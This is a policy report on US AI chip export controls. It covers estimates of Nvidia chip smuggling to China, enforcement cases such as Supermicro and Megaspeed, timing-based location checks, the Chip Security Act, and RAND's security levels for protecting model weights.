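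Renting is a better test of the dependence argument than selling. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Johor uses American hardware and software, pays an operator who needs more American chips, and can lose access at any time. The November rule discourages such rentals and gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei at home. It also makes it harder for them to have TSMC or Samsung make their own designs, which delays one route to independence and increases demand for factories inside China. A supporter of the rule would answer that the rented chips were training frontier models in the meantime. Both effects are probably real, but they happen on different timescales, and ChinaTalk's six-month estimate does not include any growth in Chinese chip production that the rule might cause.

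China's response has been limited so far. On 17 November its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures without naming any, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

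## Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled to China

The remote-access rule covers chips that are legally outside China while Chinese companies use them over the internet. Other chips enter China in breach of American law. Nobody keeps a register of these, so researchers infer the number from indictments, newspaper investigations and, more recently, customs records. Their estimates rose from a few thousand chips at most in 2023 to several hundred thousand by 2026.

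### The first estimates

In 2023 Erich Grunewald, Michael Aird and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had moved hundreds of chips, perhaps the low thousands, and forecast that the trade would grow. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October of that year, so they had little reason to pay a smuggler for an H100. In his *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen says there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024.

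Grunewald and Fist then modeled the trade in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Their model assumes two kinds of operation. In the first, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the second, front companies set up as real cloud providers, place large orders with server makers or chip companies, and send part of what they receive to China.

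Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much they order, so the model uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 5%. For 2024, the model gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

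Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers claimed to have around 100,000 H100s in total, which is close to the model's median. But CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable", and sellers can advertise chips they don't have or list the same ones twice.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the estimate in spring 2026. Its simulation gave a median of 312,000 H100e for 2025, and adding 140,000 for 2024 made a total of about 452,000. The sum treats every chip smuggled in 2024 as an H100, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were weaker A100s, so the total is probably some 40,000 too high by ChinaTalk's own method. A larger problem is that one news story can change the result substantially. The 2025 median rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, when ChinaTalk added a case in which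 prosecutors accused people at the American server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers.

### Counting chips that leave the supply chain

The most detailed estimate so far, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total separately from chips leaving legitimate sellers and from chips reaching buyers in China, since every smuggled chip has to do both.

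The first estimate, of diversion, starts from twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 that together involve about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. The largest is Supermicro's, which involves $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of these servers in China but alleges that most of the $2.5 billion worth went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all did. The middle of that range is about 106,000 H100e.

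The second is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the at least 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. The missing chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. The evidence that they went to China is weaker, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them did, with a middle estimate of about 55,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The other ten cases, which range from six chips linked to a college student to 10,000 linked to the cloud company Aperia, add roughly 30,000 H100e, bringing the total to 191,000.

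Two adjustments follow. Some of the allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated, so Epoch AI multiplies by about 0.8. It also has to allow for smuggling that no journalist or investigator has noticed, and here its central guess is that only a quarter has come to light:

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The published median for this side is 530,000. The remaining difference presumably comes from how the simulation spreads its values within each range.

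The detection rate is by far the most important guess. Nobody has measured it for chips, so Epoch AI used rates for other hidden crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expected a higher rate than for drugs, because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler also learn about the earlier shipments. The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. Using 60% in the calculation above gives about 255,000, and using 80% gives about 190,000.

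The same arithmetic shows how much depends on the two big cases:

| What reached China | Chips in known cases | If 10% came to light | If 25% came to light | If 80% came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything alleged | 282,000 | 2.3 million | 900,000 | 280,000 |
| Middle of each range | 191,000 | 1.5 million | 610,000 | 190,000 |
| As above, but nothing from Megaspeed | 136,000 | 1.1 million | 440,000 | 140,000 |
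| Only $510 million from Supermicro, nothing from Megaspeed | 59,000 | 470,000 | 190,000 | 60,000 |

All figures are in H100e. The third row may be the right one. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses, though Nvidia has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A recount does not fully settle the question, because Allen describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers before an inspection.

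Dividing every case by the same detection rate is also questionable. A rate of 25% implies that for each scheme the size of Supermicro's, three more of that size had escaped notice by April 2026. Large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones, because a little-known company has to explain why it needs tens of thousands of chips. If so, the method scales up large cases too much and small ones too little, and since large cases make up most of the total, the estimate would be too high.

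However, another very large scheme may have surfaced since. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That is more than in all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined. The report relies on two people who know her, and some of the chips may be the ones Nvidia was looking for at Megaspeed.

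### Counting chips on sale in China

The second estimate starts from resale inside China, where selling these chips isn't illegal and dealers want customers to find them. In summer 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell controlled chips. Epoch AI, following CNAS, assumed there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

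A rough version of this calculation uses the geometric mean of each range, which gives about 75 vendors selling about 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports. Epoch AI guesses that 82% of chips pass through vendors, so the total for 2024 would be about 145,000. This is somewhat low, because a few very large vendors pull the average well above 1,600. The published figure for 2024, which also draws on the diversion side, is 169,000.

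There was less reporting on the number of vendors in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much bigger sellers between April and July, when the H20 was restricted. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in those months, including almost $400 million by one dealer, Gate of the Era.

The median estimate was 700,000 H100e from the resale data and 530,000 from the diversion data. Epoch AI combined the two by averaging the simulated results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure. This is because both sets of results include a few extremely high values, and averaging spreads their influence over more of the results, which raises the median.

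Averaging the two estimates also narrowed the interval. Its lower end is 290,000, compared with 180,000 for the diversion estimate and 230,000 for the resale estimate. A narrower interval makes sense if the estimates are wrong for unrelated reasons, because their errors then partly cancel. But five of the twelve cases appear in both estimates, and the Financial Times's billion dollars may include Supermicro servers from the indictment. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

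| H100e smuggled, median and 90% interval | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

These medians are closer than the intervals would suggest, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. Two differences contribute roughly equally to the gap between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI medians. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated 280,000 smuggled chips, while ChinaTalk estimated 216,000. Epoch AI also assumed that about half of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger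 share of H100s.

### Evidence from trade records

In September 2026 two groups published evidence that does not depend on indictments or anonymous dealers. One of the two publications was *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, who also wrote the April estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, because exporters have reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia, while importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

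At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Smuggled chips often resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so if importers declared what they paid, it would buy only 90,000 to 120,000. Either number would be large for a single route and would make the lower end of Epoch AI's interval seem less likely.

The gap could also have causes other than smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sent, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong might appear in only one set of records. Customs categories are also broad. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia grew from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. Malaysia was also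 building many data centres, and the total does not distinguish chips that stayed there from chips that were sent elsewhere.

In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, falsely declared as electrical components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the total seized from the same suspected network at over $25 million. That total is less than 1% of the trade gap, though the seizures are from a later period than the gap.

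The other September study came from C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group that traces illicit networks. It found from government procurement records that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The study also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

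At about $30,000 a chip, the price the universities paid, this amounts to roughly 500 chips, less than 0.1% of 660,000. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the trade because it includes only chips that are explicitly named in documents. The study is good evidence that smuggled chips reach sensitive buyers, but it is of almost no use for estimating the total.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a much higher estimate from late 2026. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, calculated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. The firm did not give a number of chips. The headline's 1.5 million assumes that every chip is a Blackwell B200 and that the power figure covers only the chips.

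If SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, the number of chips is lower. A machine Amazon planned in 2023 needed 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, or 1.25 kilowatts each. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.2 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's interval, although a large share of Blackwells would raise the estimate. SemiAnalysis's figure may also include chips smuggled in 2026, which Epoch AI's does not.

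### What the estimates leave out

None of the smuggling totals include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk put those at about 1.03 million H100e in spring 2026, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips, though it was even less sure of the rental figure. Smuggled chips are about a third of China's compute only if the total is limited to chips physically in the country. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories, and smuggling added 660,000. Including ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips lowers the smuggled share to under a quarter. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half.

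The two routes can be hard to tell apart from outside. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) quotes a White House adviser as saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had accessed high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Financing documents cited by Grunewald indicate that Moonshot also rents banned servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Evidence that a Chinese model was trained on Blackwells therefore does not show that anyone smuggled them.

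Most of the allegations also haven't been tested in court, although prosecutors have charged people in the Supermicro case. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI's factor of 0.8 is a guess at the share of such claims that will hold up.

Relying on news reports can distort an estimate in other ways. Dealers have reason to exaggerate to reporters, and a year with few stories may only mean that editors lost interest. Cases also come to light late. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), a rack of 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre in November 2026, and its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, traced it to a Malaysian customer who had received it in late 2025. More cases from 2025 may yet emerge, which would raise the count without showing how much smuggling remains hidden.

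### What 660,000 H100e would mean for the controls

Much less smuggling would still be enough to defeat an attempt to keep a particular capability out of China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in two months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer at the end of 2026 could match V3 in the same time with about 230 of those chips. One broker in Epoch AI's database, who calls himself William, allegedly arranged a single order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. Even the low thousands of chips that the researchers guessed at in 2023 would have been enough, so the dispute over the exact total hardly matters for this purpose.

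The total matters more if the controls are meant to limit how much computing China can do. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling raised the stock of chips in China by about 55%, from 1.2 million H100e to nearly 1.9 million, with an interval of roughly 25% to 130%. Smuggled chips are also among the best available there. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which by ChinaTalk's count add up to only 224,000 H100e, although they are better at answering users' questions than that figure suggests.

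Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 H100e smuggled to China is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, similar to what Elon Musk's xAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's own AI chips reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That can be true of the world market even if smuggling supplies a third of the chips in China.

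Epoch AI judged in an earlier page, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, that smuggling was unlikely to add up to the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap with the largest American cloud companies. The April estimate is consistent with that judgment, but the SemiAnalysis figure is harder to reconcile with it. The compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a constant flow of smuggled chips would soon be small by comparison. Epoch AI's medians imply that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, which was fast enough to keep up with that growth.

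The controls hinder even buyers who get around them. A buyer who pays one and a half to two times the normal price gets half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money. Training costs were falling by a factor of about 3.6 a year at the rates Pilz and colleagues cited, so the markup is equivalent to a delay of roughly four to six months. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. Many known sales involved a few dozen or a few hundred chips, and such small batches are hard to assemble into a cluster for a frontier training run.

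Estimates of the controls' effect also have to account for buyers switching to other sources. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 ended a legal supply that had brought in about 220,000 H100e, and Epoch AI thinks the unmet demand partly explains why smuggling grew that year. After the United States reversed the restriction in July, China imposed its own restrictions on the H20, and it is unclear whether the illegal trade recovered. The November 2026 limit on overseas rentals could also push Chinese companies back towards smugglers, in which case the number of chips the rule covers would overstate how much computing power those companies lose.

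## Enforcing the chip rules

An AI chip may pass through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Others go through server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. To enforce the export rules, BIS has to find out which of these companies broke the law, often with the help of a foreign government.

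### What sellers and inspectors check

A company that needs a licence to export a chip must tell BIS who the buyer is and how many chips it will ship, and file the shipping details before the chips leave. It has less responsibility after a lawful sale. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" that it intended to divert the chips. BIS publishes warning signs, such as an order that doesn't match the buyer's stated needs. A seller that notices one has to ask questions, and it can't protect itself by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject. Prosecutors probably find it hard to build a case against a large seller under this standard, since they have to show what its employees knew.

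Foreign resellers are liable too. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but to arrest someone abroad the Justice Department has to obtain an indictment and request extradition.

BIS can also send officials to a buyer's data centre for an end-use check, to compare the chips' serial numbers with export records. Those records are running totals of what a company has received, so they don't show what should be in the building today, and the general record-keeping rules don't require an inventory. Nvidia also makes buyers of its best servers accept inspections. GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Supermicro often carry them out, although they have an incentive to keep the customer. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants used non-working replicas to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the machines run.

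Even honest inspectors can check only the places they know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine visits to nuclear facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

BIS can put a company it distrusts on the Entity List. Sellers then need a licence to send that company anything covered by US export rules, and BIS normally refuses. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS listed Megaspeed and six linked firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on 23 November 2026. They were its first additions since October 2025. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the listing left out a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that shipping any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with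 US trade ban*). Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* mostly supports BIS's reading, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. Under either reading, the owners of a listed firm can still set up a new shell company.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

On 17 November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments jointly reported that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today. Commerce also claimed that fines in export cases were 18 times higher than under President Biden. That comparison includes cases unrelated to smuggled AI chips, and one settlement can change it a great deal. One American company paid $140 million over software that helped the Chinese military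 simulate missiles, according to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

| Case | Value | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors charged two others |
| Supermicro employees and a contractor | $2.5 billion of servers, $510 million of it explicitly traced to China | Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 |
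| Taiwan | 74 servers, about $40 million | Prosecutors charged several people in August 2026 |
| Megaspeed | No amount in the joint statement | Criminal investigation, with no charges announced by mid-November 2026 |

In the Texas case, Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports. They exported or tried to export the chips between October 2024 and May 2025 (Justice Department, *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in payments from China to Hsu and the company. He faced up to ten years in prison, and his sentencing was set for 18 February 2026 (Fox 4, *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*). Prosecutors also charged two businessmen, including the head of a Virginia IT company, with conspiracy (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Shutdown of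 Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025).

The defendants in the Supermicro case are a co-founder of the company, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. Each faces three charges, for conspiring to break export law, to smuggle and to defraud the United States, according to CFO Dive. Agents arrested two of them on the day the court unsealed the indictment, and the third was still a fugitive, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis).

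The Taiwanese case is very small compared with estimates of the whole trade. But if each of the 74 servers held the usual eight chips, the buyers would have received 592 chips, more than the 512 that DeepSeek used to train R1 from V3.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to MeriTalk's summary of the joint statement. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it has obeyed the law. Singapore is separately investigating whether the company made false declarations about servers, and whether servers it sent to Malaysia went on to another country.

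BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after the inspection. Agencies sometimes wait to avoid warning a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the visit. A shortage of money doesn't explain the delay well either, because a listing costs far less than an investigation. Politics may have mattered more. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the government had also held off listing DeepSeek, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay over Megaspeed. Any chips that reached China in the meantime probably can't be recovered.

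### BIS's budget and the size of the trade

In June 2025, CNAS put BIS's yearly budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement. That money has to cover every kind of controlled export, including goods bound for Russia. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three cases reported in the press. At the price per chip in the Supermicro indictment, the chips smuggled in 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, would be worth about $8.5 billion, more than 150 times the enforcement budget.

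The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS in the 2026 fiscal year and $450 million in 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even the larger sum would not be enough. CNAS argued that extra funding would probably pay for itself, because several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to fines of over $200 million. It also recommended paying whistleblowers a share of the fines. The American stock-market regulator has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011, at 10 to 30% of each penalty, which implies penalties of $7 to $22 billion. A similar scheme might work for chips, since many people handle each shipment, but the government can collect large fines only from companies whose money it can reach.

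### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Inspectors cannot visit every data centre, so researchers have looked for ways to check chips' locations remotely. GPS is a poor choice because researchers have faked its signals with about $200 of equipment, and the real signals may not reach a chip inside a building. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended a method based on timing instead.

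Advanced AI chips contain a secret key with which they can prove their identity. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies using its key, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the route adds delays. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

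IAPS applied this method to a server in Osaka, using real internet delays. A signal took 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between Osaka and Tokyo, so a chip answering at that speed is at most 933 km from Osaka and cannot be in China. From Shanghai the signal took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. A chip with that result could be in China or somewhere legal with a slow connection, so a regulator would have to investigate. Slow connections are common. The average delay between Seoul and Shanghai is about the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far from Seoul.

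A server therefore has to be much closer to the chip than to the nearest forbidden country. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a server there can show that a chip is outside Russia only if the reply takes less than a millisecond. The check is easier in Malaysia and Singapore, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. Any chip that answers a Singapore server in well under 20 milliseconds is not in China.

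The method doesn't work on chips that are switched off, in a warehouse or in transit. An owner might also use an unusually fast private connection, or break into the servers, to make a chip seem closer than it is. Regulators could allow for fast connections by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. But the Tokyo chip's limit would then be 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS warned that more than half of legally placed chips might fail this stricter test.

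For these reasons, researchers at Georgetown University recommend using timing to find leads and inspections to follow them up. Their CSET report, *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), concludes that the system would raise smugglers' costs but has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a check that needs no new technology. BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If a company had diverted a tenth of its chips, 22 requests would have a 90% chance of including a diverted one (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). This would cause little disruption, since one operator already replaced about nine in every 2,000 such chips a year because of faults. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would have to recognise counterfeits.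 The Georgetown researchers consider this method less robust than timing.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for advanced chips sold abroad. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version that gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which might be a location check or periodic audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move evidence away before a periodic audit.

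The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Researchers had already built a basic working tracking system for the H100, and Nvidia was developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips.

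On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for US government audits. Nvidia also promised to hire three compliance and security officers and continue its checks at customers' sites. Installation was previously optional, so this is a real change, but a company could avoid running the software by sending its chips on to China before connecting them. The Georgetown researchers also want a certified third party to operate any such system, because a chip seller has a conflict of interest.

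As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the last committee chairman who needed to approve it had done so the day before, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure removed from it.

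### Cost, trust and rented chips

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at up to $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia, which sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to China in three months of 2026, could easily afford that. The top estimate would take more than a fifth of BIS's $55 million enforcement budget, and investigating the leads would cost extra.

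The effect of built-in controls on foreign customers' trust is harder to estimate, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether that trust would survive them. Buyers already have reason to be suspicious. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), Reuters found that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that under the bill companies would prove where their chips are, without the government watching them, and that BIS could then approve more exports. This might persuade a buyer in Malaysia who now needs a licence for every shipment, if BIS does make approval easier in return.

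Some buyers may fear that the United States will use the system for more than stopping smugglers. Timing reveals little private information, because it can only locate a chip to a region or, at best, to within about 10 km. But IAPS also discusses chips that shut down or slow down when they can't prove their location. A government that could disable another country's data centres might be tempted to do so in a trade dispute. Timing alone doesn't give a government that power, and a law could keep the two features separate.

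Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Stricter location checks could push Chinese companies towards renting computing capacity, which the November remote-access rule limits through checks on customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, but timing signals can't measure that, so auditors would have to rely on the companies' own records.

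## Protecting model weights from theft and copying

Chip controls hold back a rival that has to train its own model. Someone who steals a trained model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, which a smuggler or a cloud company could easily supply. Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, without access to its weights. By 2026 the US government was treating both theft and distillation as threats to the lead that its chip controls are meant to protect.

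### What a thief saves

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could generate about 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,500 words for every person alive, before spending as much as OpenAI spent on training.

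The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. This is a small barrier, because many employees know the design and an outsider might be able to infer it from the weights.

Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. Its weights are public, so nobody has to steal them, but its costs are unusually well documented. Pre-training used 2,048 H800s for about 54 days. A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, enough for one copy with its weights stored at four bits each. Renting the server at $1.80 an hour per chip costs about $14 an hour, so the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for training would pay for 44 years of use. Running a model on a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so V3's training compute would be enough to process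 about 44 trillion tokens.

The November 2026 limit on rented chips, about 758 H100s, allows 94 of these servers. A company that could not train a frontier model within the limit could still run many copies of a stolen one.

Guarding weights matters mainly for the newest models, because the access effect makes older weights cheaper to replace each year. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it.

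RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and found evidence that attackers had already used most of them against real organisations. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the corresponding class.

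| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Good practice throughout the company, weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
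| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Isolated storage, safeguards built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen if it leaves a spare copy unguarded.

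Weights have one advantage over other secrets because their size makes them slow to copy. GPT-4's weights probably take up terabytes. SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying a single terabyte would take almost twelve days, but the connection could still send customers more than 100,000 words of text a second. Some of the experts thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

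The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and nobody has shown that following them would protect a company from the attackers they describe.

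In 2024 RAND judged Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible to achieve because the necessary equipment did not yet exist, and it expected companies to need help from national security agencies. Nevo has since called for a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A first version of a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in 2026. Even a company that met the standard could lose its methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a research idea, unlike weights, can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

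### What companies promise and what outsiders know

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared AI companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that eleven cover the security of model weights and nine set capability thresholds.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. It used to commit the company to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some protections, such as a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies adopt them too, because adopting them alone might make it fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety.

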